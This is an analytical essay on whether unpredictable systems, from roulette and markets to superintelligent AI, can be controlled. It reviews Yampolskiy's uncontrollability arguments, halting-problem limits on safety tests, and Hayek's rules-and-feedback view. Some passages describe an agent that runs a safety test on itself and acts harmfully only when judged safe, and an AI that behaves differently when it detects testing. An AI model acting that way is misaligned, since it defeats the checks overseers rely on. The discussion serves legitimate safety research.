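# Can unpredictable systems be useful and controllable?

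## What it means to predict, rely on and control a system

A system is unpredictable when nobody can work out in advance what it will do. Markets, evolving populations, legislatures, the weather and many computer programs are all unpredictable in this sense. People live with such systems and often benefit from them. Insurers make money from accidents they could not have foreseen, and plant breeders get new varieties from mutations that nobody chose. Engineers and economists have long disputed whether anyone can also control such a system, and the dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies sell systems whose particular outputs they cannot forecast. Part of the dispute is verbal, because people use "unpredictable" for different complaints: that a system breaks down, that nobody can stop it, or that it is no use to them.

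### Four properties

Predictability is how well someone can know something about a system in advance, so it depends on who is predicting and what they are trying to predict. Yampolskiy (2019) points out in *Unpredictability of AI* that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would make on a given turn but could predict that it would play to win. A forecast can concern a single action, an outcome, an average over many outcomes or a failure, and a system may be easy to predict in one of these respects and practically impossible to predict in another.

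As for the someone, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the forecasting of AI successes and failures as a research field, builds the forecaster into the definition. Take a family of forecasters F and a budget b of data, computing power and time. The unpredictability of the system is then the error that the best forecaster in the family still makes on average:

Q = min over p in F(b) of E[S(p, v)]

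Here p is the forecaster's stated probability, v is the outcome, and S is a penalty that grows with the difference between them. On this definition, a system can become more predictable without changing if the forecaster gets a better instrument.

A system is reliable if it does what is required repeatedly and under changed conditions. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A system can be predictable without being reliable. For example, an AI model that always fails has an unpredictability of zero under the formula above.

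To control a system is to act on it so that its outcomes stay within a target set with a stated probability. The target set is the range of outcomes the controller will accept, and the controller can be a person, a rule or a device. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), an international technical specification, is similarly broad. It describes the controller as "a human or another external agent" and treats controllability as a matter of degree. Prediction and control can each exist without the other. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse to the second but cannot move it. A thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees, its target set, nearly all the time, even though nobody knows when someone will next open a window.

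*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* instead describes control by its means, which are the abilities to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. These abilities are useful, but they amount to control only if using them brings the outcome back into the target set, and stopping a system can itself cause a disaster. Dulac and colleagues recount the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software were reliable and performed correctly, but the landing was out of control because the designers had not accounted for how they would interact. Leveson told MIT News that such accidents, among components that have not failed,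 are becoming more common as systems contain more software.

A system is useful to someone if it leaves them better off than the next best option, even after counting the harm from its failures. Rain is useful to a farmer who has no control over it. Unreliable systems can be useful too. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, and a simple formula based on how winding the road is predicts its performance well. For two others, no simple pattern in the road or the fog predicts when they will do badly. The first car is still useful on straight roads, but buyers usually see only the average, so they can't tell it apart from cars that might fail anywhere.

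### The wheel and the casino

Roulette illustrates several of these distinctions. Of the 37 pockets on a European wheel, 18 are red, 18 are black and one is a green zero. A customer who puts one euro on red wins a euro with probability 18/37 and loses it with probability 19/37, so the house expects to gain 1/37 of a euro, or about 2.7 cents. (Some casinos return half the stake when the ball lands on zero, which halves the expected gain, but these figures ignore that rule.) This expectation is nearly useless as a forecast of a single spin, because the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average, is almost exactly one euro, about 37 times the expected gain.

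If customers place a million such bets, each on its own spin, the casino's expected gains add up to 1,000,000/37, or about 27,000 euros. Because the bets are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add up, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets, to about 1,000 euros. The casino would lose money overall only if the result fell 27 standard deviations below its expected value, which for practical purposes never happens. If its target set is "a gain of more than 24,000 euros", the casino can hit the target with a probability of about 99.9% by setting the payouts, without forecasting any spin.

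It is a little surprising that the odds are so steady, because a wheel and a ball obey ordinary mechanics, which involves no chance. The mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf explained why. On a wheel with many alternating red and black arcs and a fixed pointer, the starting speed determines where the wheel stops. The faster the spin, the thinner the bands of starting speeds that lead to red or to black, so any smooth spread of human hand speeds covers about as much of one as of the other. The odds become exactly equal only as the speeds grow without limit. *Less is Different* (2011), a study of how regular large-scale behaviour emerges from small-scale detail, acknowledges that nobody spins a wheel arbitrarily fast, but notes that such analyses also show how quickly the odds approach equality, so realistic spins come close enough.

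The steady total depends on something else, though, and it is easy to overlook. The bets have to be independent. Suppose that customers stake the same million euros but crowd onto the same colour of the same spins:

| How customers stake the million euros | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Chance that the house loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet on each of 1,000,000 spins | €27,000 | €1,000 | practically none |
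| 1,000 matching bets on each of 1,000 spins | €27,000 | €31,600 | about 19% |
| 1,000,000 matching bets on one spin | €27,000 | €1,000,000 | 48.6% |

Every row has the same edge and the same number of bets. In the last row, the casino has a million customers but faces the same risk as a person who stakes everything on one bet.

The link between bets need not be this strong. If each bet has standard deviation σ and any two bets have correlation ρ, the total of n bets has variance nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a million bets and a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the total is about 100,000 euros, nearly four times the expected gain. Accepting more bets does not help, because the standard deviation of the average result per bet never falls below about ten cents, while the expected gain per bet is 2.7 cents.

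Engineers can make the same mistake when they add backup parts. If each of three engines fails on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a trillion. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off three newly fitted oil plugs. Multiplying the probabilities was not valid for that aircraft, because a single maintenance mistake had affected every engine.

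### Where unpredictability comes from

Ignorance of the future has at least five sources, and collecting more data does not work equally well against all of them.

Unpredictability that comes from pure chance is the hardest to reduce. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and predicts a 70% chance of heads every time still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Recording more tosses helps a forecaster find the 70%, but once it is known, more data can't improve predictions of the next toss.

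Unpredictability that comes from missing information is different, because data can reduce it. In roulette, casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the croupier launches the ball, and during that time the result is largely a problem in mechanics. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (Small and Tse, 2012) models the ball as staying on the outer rim until its angular speed falls to √((g/r) tan α), where g is gravitational acceleration, r is the radius of the ball's path and α is the slope of the track. On a level table that speed is the same every time, so a player who measures the ball's speed and how quickly it is slowing can calculate when it will drop, then use the wheel's motion to work out which part of the wheel will be underneath. The player will still often be wrong, because the ball bounces off metal deflectors and the ridges between pockets. But by timing the turns of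 the ball and wheel on a casino-grade wheel, Small and Tse demonstrated an expected return of at least 18%, compared with −2.7% for a random bet.

Then there is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. The weather is the familiar example. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that an error in measuring today's atmosphere doubles every two days. Instruments ten times as accurate then buy a little over three extra doublings, or between six and seven more days of useful forecast. The next tenfold improvement buys the same six or seven days again. Data postpone the failure of the forecast at a price that keeps multiplying. (Sensitivity of this sort has a benefit for whoever wants to steer, since small pushes have large effects, and control theorists have made use of it.)

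Complete data is not always enough to predict what a process will do. The complex behaviour of some programs cannot be predicted without running them, which is how Yampolskiy summarises the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour by a fixed rule based on the colours of their neighbours. Even if the rule is simple and the whole starting row is known, there may be no quicker way to find the thousandth row than to compute the 999 before it, so a faster computer would help but more observation would not. However, Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible automata become predictable when only their large-scale behaviour is described.

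The last source is adaptation, where the system changes because someone has forecast it or tried to control it. Small and Tse retell the story of Jagger, an English mechanic who is supposed to have gone to Monte Carlo in 1873 with six assistants. For five weeks they logged every spin at six tables and found that each wheel had its own bias. Jagger won for a week. The casino then swapped the wheels between tables, and his winnings stopped until he learned to recognise individual wheels by their marks. He won again, and the casino began moving the partitions between the pockets. The details vary between tellings and may be partly legend, but in the story five weeks of good data lost their value because Jagger used them. More data would have helped him only until the casino changed the wheels again.

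### Systems that adapt

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that change their behaviour in response to each other and to outside pressure. A casino is a small example, because its managers, customers and cheats all adapt, though its roulette wheel does not. *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (Holland, 2006) gives markets, ecosystems, the immune system and the Internet as other examples, and the Santa Fe Institute's *complex adaptive system* also includes corporations and whole societies. Holland finds four features in all such systems. The parts, which he calls agents, act at the same time and send each other signals. They follow conditional rules, such as "if this signal, then that act". They combine a few tested routines to deal with new situations, and they replace rules that serve them badly.

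That last feature most undermines the usual forecasting methods. Much of the mathematics of prediction involves finding a resting point or a cycle to which a system returns, and Holland argues that when agents keep revising their rules, such states are short-lived at best. Forecasters also cannot study the parts separately and add up the results. *Adaptive Computation* (2016), a review of Holland's work, adds that adaptive systems build internal models of their surroundings and use them to make predictions, so a system whose surroundings include a controller may also be predicting what the controller will do.

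Holland writes that every carefully studied complex adaptive system has "lever points", where a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect, as a vaccine does on the immune system. He also admits that there is no theory for finding them.

### Three views

There are three views on whether unpredictable systems can be controlled. The first is that control requires prediction, so people who cannot foresee what a system will do cannot promise to keep it within acceptable bounds. The second is that rules and feedback can replace detailed prediction, provided that the controller knows the general kind of outcome to expect (the economist Friedrich Hayek's "pattern prediction") and can correct what goes wrong. The third is that the parts of an adaptive system adjust to a rule or measurement, so one that works at first stops working.

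The disagreement is partly about what a controller has to know beforehand. Dulac and colleagues observe that nobody needs to predict every cause of a sinking in order to provide lifeboats. That is true, but the shipowner does predict that ships sometimes sink and that the lifeboats will float when they do. Almost nobody defends control without any foresight, so the dispute is over the minimum needed.

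Whether an unpredictable system can be relied on and controlled also depends on the target set. A casino can tolerate half a million losing spins because only the total matters to it. If the target set rules out even one event of a certain kind, a good average is not enough, and someone has to foresee that event or make it impossible. It also depends on whether the conditions that make averages and corrections work will last as long as people rely on them. Failures have to stay independent of one another, and the system has to keep responding to the controller as it did when the controller last measured it.

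## The view that an unpredictable AI cannot be controlled

People who think control requires prediction usually have in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass the best human minds. Several authors have tried to prove this view, starting from the definition of superintelligence, the theory of computation or the nature of deliberation.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, calls an AI unpredictable if people cannot precisely and consistently predict its specific actions, even when they know its ultimate goals. His proof that a superintelligence must be unpredictable starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person,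 so nobody can predict its decisions.

Chess engines are a good test of this reasoning because they already play better than any human. If an amateur could predict every move an engine would make, the amateur could play those moves against a grandmaster and win. So the proof works for chess, but only when it is about predicting every move without help. The amateur could still run a second copy of the engine to predict its moves, or guess that the engine will recapture a queen.

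The result of the game is much easier to forecast than the moves. On the usual rating scale, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. As the engine improves, the amateur can be more confident of losing but gets no better at guessing its moves.

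Yampolskiy accepts this. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, on the "weird balance" between actions that nobody can predict and outcomes that people can. He also discusses Vinge's Principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which holds that a lesser intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a greater one. Vinge was gloomy about the future and wrote that authors who tried to imagine it felt "an opaque wall" in front of them. Under the principle, an agent that designs a more intelligent agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Yudkowsky and a co-author, Herreshoff, thought that the designer might still predict the consequences by inspecting the design.

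Yampolskiy worries about how an AI will reach its goal, because there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state of the world and he thinks the great majority are unsafe. Chess avoids this problem because an engine can only output moves, the software rejects illegal ones, and no legal move injures anybody. A system with access to bank accounts and laboratories has no such list of permitted moves, so its controller needs to know both that it will reach its goal and that it will not do certain things on the way. This still requires far less than knowing every step, just as a passenger who cannot predict a taxi driver's turns can be quite sure that the driver will not steer into a river.

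It is harder to be sure of controlling a system that knows methods its controllers don't. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can win by methods people could not have recognised in advance as successful. People in the tenth century, for example, could not have listed what people in the twentieth would be able to do. But chemists know enough chemistry to be confident that no ordinary reagent will turn lead into gold, however clever the person mixing it. Yampolskiy reports both arguments. Together they suggest that a controller should look for limits that hold whatever method the system uses, because a list of blocked methods will have gaps.

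He concedes that unpredictability in his sense does not prevent statistical forecasts that are better than chance. He concludes that a 100% safe AI is impossible, but that people can still strive for "Safer AI" because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) grants that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, but writes that where human extinction is possible "there is no such thing as partial safety". He examines the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that anyone who could control it could control simpler systems too. This is a reasonable research strategy, but a proof that nobody can control the worst case would leave open whether people can control weaker systems or systems built differently. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases to future work.

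The 2020 paper also contains an argument that does not depend on prediction. In its example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. He concludes that people can keep control and risk foolish or malicious orders, or give control to the machine, but cannot have both control and safety. This conclusion assumes that whoever gives the orders has control. If control instead means keeping outcomes within a target set, the car that pulls over safely is under better control than the one that stops at once.

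In a later podcast interview, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs premise by premise, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He also likens it to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds, because physics forbids perpetual motion, whereas the claim that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs forever is a generalisation from experience.

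Lasting safety also does not require zero risk in any given year. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of failure within a century, but if the risk is 0.1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance of failure stays below 0.2% forever. A system can therefore carry some risk every year without being certain to fail eventually. However, nobody knows how to make the risk from a self-modifying system fall this way.

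### A general test for safety

The second argument concerns testing a system before running it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can take any other program, together with its input, and always work out correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A perfect safety test would be able to do this, as the following steps show:

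1. Suppose there is a program, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. T cannot hurt anyone while it is isolated. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
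4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. No program can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. A test that worked on the resulting HaltHarm program would also settle Goldbach's conjecture, which states that no such number exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to AI by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which is to stop the superintelligence whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

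A month later, Jaime Sevilla and John Burden replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They accept the mathematics but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have formally verified a whole operating system.

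Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who otherwise side with the pessimists, give another parallel in *Pessimism about AI Safety*. Suppose a program behaves like a calculator if some Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) halts, and misbehaves if it does not. No general test can decide whether programs like this are calculators. People still build working calculators, because they do not make the arithmetic depend on an unsolved halting problem.

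The theorem also does not rule out a test that may reject programs it cannot classify. Alfonseca and colleagues require the controller to let harmless programs run. Without that requirement, a test could be designed to approve a program only after finding a proof that it is safe, and to reject everything else when time runs out. It would never approve a harmful program, as long as the proof's assumptions about the world were true, but it would also reject many harmless ones, which may be a serious drawback. Limiting running time is an even simpler precaution, because an operator can stop a program after an hour without knowing whether it would ever stop on its own.

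*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a newer version of the argument, and the same point applies to it. For any test that labels every agent safe or unsafe, one can construct an agent that the test mislabels. The agent has a copy of the test and of its own code, and it runs the test on itself. It then makes only harmless requests if the result is "unsafe", and a dangerous one if the result is "safe". A cautious test that labels this agent unsafe is wrong, but the only loss is the use of one harmless agent.

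Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a safety test could give approximate answers, which programmers already accept for other unsolvable problems. In the best case, they write, the test would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) does not include this passage. Its abstract also calls containment impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment".

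How widely the reply applies depends on the tasks an AI performs. Sevilla and Burden suggest that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that large language models with external memory can already simulate any Turing machine, and they want engineers to show that highly intelligent systems can do without this ability. This demand seems too strict, because an ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people still verify some of the software on it. But the restriction would hamper an AI whose job is to write and run new code, since each new program would need its own check.

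Some designers would have another AI do that checking. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that this only moves the gap to the second AI, because someone then has to verify that AI, and that an overseer weaker than the system it audits has blind spots in which the system could change unnoticed. This is a good reason not to expect that every possible self-modifying system can be certified, but it does not establish how large the gap is for a particular one.

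In their closing discussion, Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. People still open apps every day, confident that this won't happen, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence that learns and adapts. Their doubt is reasonable, but it does not follow from the theorem, which also applies to phones. Sevilla and Burden reject the claim that AI is unpredictable in principle, but they also warn that complex programs can have unintended consequences in practice and call this a great potential source of risk.

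### The prediction problem

In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the most basic problem in AI safety is predicting whether a system's behaviour will tend to produce outcomes in the target set. They call this the prediction problem. They say that alignment, the attempt to build AI whose values match people's own, depends on solving it, because knowing that a system is aligned requires predicting what kinds of states it will work towards.

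An obvious answer is that knowing an AI's goal is enough to control it. People who know that the Go program AlphaGo aims to win do not need to know its next move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this depends on what a goal, or "utility function", is. It might just be a summary of what the system tends to do, just as saying that rabbits want carrots might only mean that they tend to eat them. In that case, saying that an AI does not want to hurt people only means that it tends not to hurt them, which is what the controller was trying to find out.

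The system might instead learn its utility function in training. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. It may have learned to solve labyrinths, or it may have learned to like red floors, in which case it might start painting the ground if someone gives it red paint. If engineers could write the utility function directly into the system, they would know it, and that would solve the prediction problem. But the systems closest to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as people, do not work this way, and the paper calls the idea a technological fantasy.

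Their charge of circularity is hasty, because a summary of what a rabbit has eaten so far is evidence about what it will eat tomorrow. The real difficulty is whether past behaviour is a good guide to behaviour in new conditions, as with the robot and the red paint. Some mathematical work now addresses this question.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI chooses whatever its internal model of the world implies is best, and that this model is right about the effects of the AI's decisions in the conditions where people have observed the AI. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which work for 40% and 60% of patients respectively. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the earlier patients had. One internal model that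 fits all the observations implies success rates of 20% and 80% for the new patients, so the AI would choose the second treatment. Another fits equally well but implies 80% and 40%, so the AI would choose the first. The doctors cannot find out which model the AI has by watching it treat more patients like the earlier ones.

Observers can sometimes rule out at least one of an AI's possible decisions, in which case Bellot and colleagues call the AI "weakly predictable". In this example, let q be the share of earlier patients who already had the new blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of the better and worse treatments among them. The observers can rule out the worse treatment if q(1 + a − b) > 1. With success rates of 90% and 10%, q has to be above about 56%. Predictions are therefore more reliable when the new conditions were already common in the old data. If observers can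 rule out every unsafe decision, they have a safety guarantee even if they don't know which of the remaining decisions the AI will make.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that the prediction problem may have no solution. Their self-prediction argument has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the results of its own deliberation.
2. If there is a safety-prediction algorithm for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects how likely it is to act outside the target set.

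If both premises are true, no safety-prediction algorithm exists. The first premise rests on the intuition that a person has to weigh the reasons to know where they lead. An outsider with a perfect brain scan might predict whether someone will choose pasta or ratatouille, but the calculation would take far more work than the choice. The second premise assumes that a safety-prediction algorithm must be simpler than the AI, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI can use any mechanism simpler than itself.

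The paper considers some ways around this problem. Designers might make an AI that cannot run the algorithm or see its own code, but nobody knows how to do this for a system that learns flexibly. The algorithm might instead be more complex than the AI, but then the algorithm would need its own safety test unless it was complex without being intelligent.

Another difficulty is that the self-prediction argument applies only to systems that are able to do harm and have to decide against it. A chess program may search for minutes before it moves, but a programmer can prove beforehand that it will return a legal move, and the program could contain that proof without cutting its search short. It is therefore possible to be certain about the limits of a deliberation without knowing its result. If the harmful actions are outside those limits, no deliberation can make them more likely.

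Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions. They note that people predict their own decisions all the time and can be fairly sure, for example, of not having ice cream for dinner. But they give two reasons why such predictions are not enough. First, when the stakes are this high, they want predictions with provable error margins, and no reliable method yields these for the systems likely to become AGI. Second, they appeal to the good regulator theorem, a result from cybernetics that they take to mean that a controller must contain a model as complex as the system it controls.

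They conclude that if nobody can show that AGI is safe, safety researchers should work on preventing it, which means telling dangerous research from harmless research and suppressing the dangerous kind. They discuss legal limits on the power of personal computers, surveillance, and hardware that blocks dangerous software, and admit that none of these is appealing. They cite nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can slow the spread of a technology, and the screening of DNA orders as a model for companies that sell computing power. They do not want to discourage alignment research, and decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Limits on hardware would be a kind of control that does not require predicting what an AI will do, although it would require predicting how companies and governments would respond.

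PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists no published version of the essay among Hellrigel-Holderbaum's papers. His later work puts more weight on how people might use an AI that does what they want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, and that robustness, AI control methods and especially good governance are essential for reducing that risk.

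### Which predictions control needs

Each argument rules out some kind of prediction, but a controller needs that kind only in certain circumstances:

| Argument | Prediction it rules out | When a controller would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's proof | Every decision of a superintelligence, by a person without help | When only one exact sequence of actions is acceptable |
| The halting-problem argument | A correct verdict on the safety of every possible program | When the controller must judge any program and may never refuse a safe one |
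| The self-prediction argument, if its premises hold | Certainty from a simple algorithm that the AI could run on itself | When the AI is able to do harm and the target set allows no chance of it |
| Bellot and colleagues' result | What an AI will do in some new conditions, from its past behaviour alone | When the controller cannot inspect the AI, restrict it or test it in those conditions |

None of this rules out keeping a system's outcomes within a target set with a stated probability. But someone has to justify that probability, so Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's demand for error margins is hard to dismiss. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such trials. These estimates hold only while the conditions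 of use match those of the trials, and they may not match if an AI meets new situations or can tell a trial from real use. If recovery from a single failure might be impossible, even three million trials may not be enough, and a controller would have more reason to limit what the system can do than to keep improving the forecast.

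## The view that rules and feedback can govern what nobody can predict

Economists argued about whether rules could replace forecasts long before anyone asked the same question about AI. The best-known case for rules comes from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who argued against central planning and, later, against trying to maintain full employment by managing total spending. He thought both policies required knowledge no government could have.

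### Why nobody can gather the data

Hayek gave the general argument in *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964) and applied it to economic policy in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He argued that physics advanced quickly because physicists can often explain an event with a few variables, or with the frequencies of many similar events. He used Warren Weaver's term "unorganized complexity" for cases where people can rely on frequencies, as casinos do. An economy has organised complexity, so the result also depends on how the parts are connected. If 2% of firms close every year, that figure is little help in predicting next year's car production, because one of those firms might be the only maker of a part that every car needs.

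To predict particular prices, an economist would need facts about each participant in the market. A baker knows that her oven is failing, a farmer knows that his lower field is too wet to sow, and the price of bread depends on thousands of such facts. The equations of Léon Walras, a founder of mathematical economics, include a term for each of these facts, so anyone who knew them all could calculate every price. Vilfredo Pareto, who developed the same theory, called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could know them all. Hayek also cites sixteenth-century Spanish scholars who held that only God could know the mathematical price.

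Hayek thought missing information, rather than chance or chaos, prevents prediction. He believed a computer could easily work out the outcome once someone had all the facts. His example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. Observers who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find these things out. If anything, he was too optimistic, because a tiny error in measuring a kick can lead to a wrong prediction about whether the ball goes in off the post.

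However, the argument rules out only exact prediction. A supermarket can order roughly the right amount of milk without knowing who will come in. People have to find out case by case how good a rough forecast can be.

### Pattern predictions and how to test them

Hayek calls a theory an "explanation of the principle" if it describes how a kind of system works but does not yet include the particular numbers. A pattern prediction is what such a theory implies without those numbers.

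Suppose that employers want to hire a − bw people at a wage of w, and that c + dw people want jobs, where b and d are positive. The two numbers match at the wage w* = (a − c)/(b + d). If a law or an agreement holds the wage above w*, the number of people left without work is

(c + dw) − (a − bw) = (b + d)(w − w*)

An economist who knows none of the four numbers can still predict that some people will be out of work and that raising the wage further will increase that number, though she can't say how many.

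In the lecture, Hayek makes a similar prediction about the whole economy. He says that if the supply of money stays constant, a general increase in wages will lead to unemployment. He adds that his theory would be false if wages rose generally under that condition and unemployment did not follow.

In practice, a failed prediction might not refute the theory, because workers might have become more productive in the meantime. Employers would then want more of them at any given wage, and w* would be higher. A defender of the theory could suggest this after any failed prediction. The philosopher Scott Scheall points out in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* that every science has this problem. When black swans turned up in Australia, someone determined to believe that all swans are white could have blamed the Australian climate for distorting birdwatchers' vision. A fair test of Hayek's prediction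 would therefore require its defenders to say beforehand how large a rise in productivity would excuse a failure.

A successful pattern prediction may fit several theories. Hayek also predicted in 1974 that substantial unemployment was bound to return once inflation stopped accelerating, because years of extra money had drawn workers into jobs that could not last. Unemployment in the United States reached 10.8% in late 1982, after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to bring inflation down. But Hayek's Keynesian opponents also expected lower spending to raise unemployment, so the rise was weak evidence for his explanation.

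Hayek knew that predictions of patterns are harder to test. The philosopher Karl Popper had made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, and preferred simple theories because fewer observations can refute them. An astronomer can refute "the orbit is a circle" with fewer measurements than "the orbit is an ellipse". Mihnea Moldoveanu, in an introduction to a reprint of Hayek's 1964 essay, describes Hayek as accepting weaker tests to gain more insight, and compares this with chaos theory, which also predicts patterns. He adds that mathematicians can sometimes turn a pattern into a precise test. For example, let x be an insect population as a share of the largest possible one, and let next year's share be rx(1 − x). When r is 3.9, small errors in x soon make any forecast unreliable. But the model also implies that the population settles at one level if r is between 1 and 3, and begins to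 alternate between high and low years just above 3. A biologist who can vary r can check where the alternation begins.

### The gardener

At the end of the lecture, Hayek advises people to stop shaping society as a craftsman shapes his handiwork, and to provide the right environment for it to grow, as a gardener does for plants. *Kinds of Order in Society* (1981), a reprint of an essay he wrote in the 1960s, explains how this would work, using crystals as an example. Nobody can build a crystal by putting each molecule in its place, but a chemist can create the conditions in which a crystal forms. The chemist cannot choose where a given molecule will end up, or even the size of each crystal. Hayek argues that, in general, people who set conditions can produce far more complex orders than people who place every part, but they can control only the general features.

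Laws are the main conditions that people in a society can set deliberately. Hayek wanted laws, such as the rules of property and contract, that apply to everyone and give nobody a particular job. People can then act on what they know, within limits that others can rely on. He thought that an authority could not improve the result by giving orders to individuals, because it would not know the circumstances that led them to act as they did.

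A government that follows this advice has to choose a target set of general features. It can aim for shops that usually have bread, but it cannot also promise to keep a particular bakery open. It still needs some foresight, just as a gardener has to know that frost kills tomatoes. The gardening comparison also allows more intervention than Hayek wanted, since gardeners pull up individual weeds and tie stems to canes.

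### Prices as feedback

Setting the conditions is not enough unless something also corrects people's mistakes. Hayek used cybernetics to describe how a market does this. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1947, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is negative feedback, in which a system responds to a gap between its actual state and its target state by reducing it. People, for instance, sweat when they are too hot and shiver when they are too cold.

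In a market, the gap is between what people expected and what they got. Suppose a potter makes bowls expecting to sell them for ten euros each, but customers will pay only seven. She makes fewer bowls or switches to plates, and other potters do the same until the price is closer to what they expect. None of them has to know why customers lost interest. Hayek concluded that a market can make most plans fit together only if some plans fail, including those of people who did nothing wrong. The biologist Garrett Hardin, whose work Hayek read, compared bankruptcies with the deaths of badly adapted animals. An all-knowing designer could avoid both kinds of waste, but no such designer exists.

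Historians disagree about how much cybernetics influenced Hayek. Oliva (2015), in *The Road to Servomechanisms*, thinks it helped him answer a question he had raised in 1937, which was how the plans of separate people come to agree. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, finds that Hayek had the main parts of his account before he read the cyberneticians, and that he mostly borrowed their vocabulary. On Lewis's reading, cybernetics helped Hayek chiefly in his case against "social justice", because a market that has to disappoint people cannot also pay them what they think they deserve. Hayek published his account of prices as a means of communication in 1945, which supports Lewis's view. The extent of the influence matters because using the word "feedback" does not supply an engineer's proof of stability. Oliva notes that Hayek never developed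 a formal cybernetic model of the price system.

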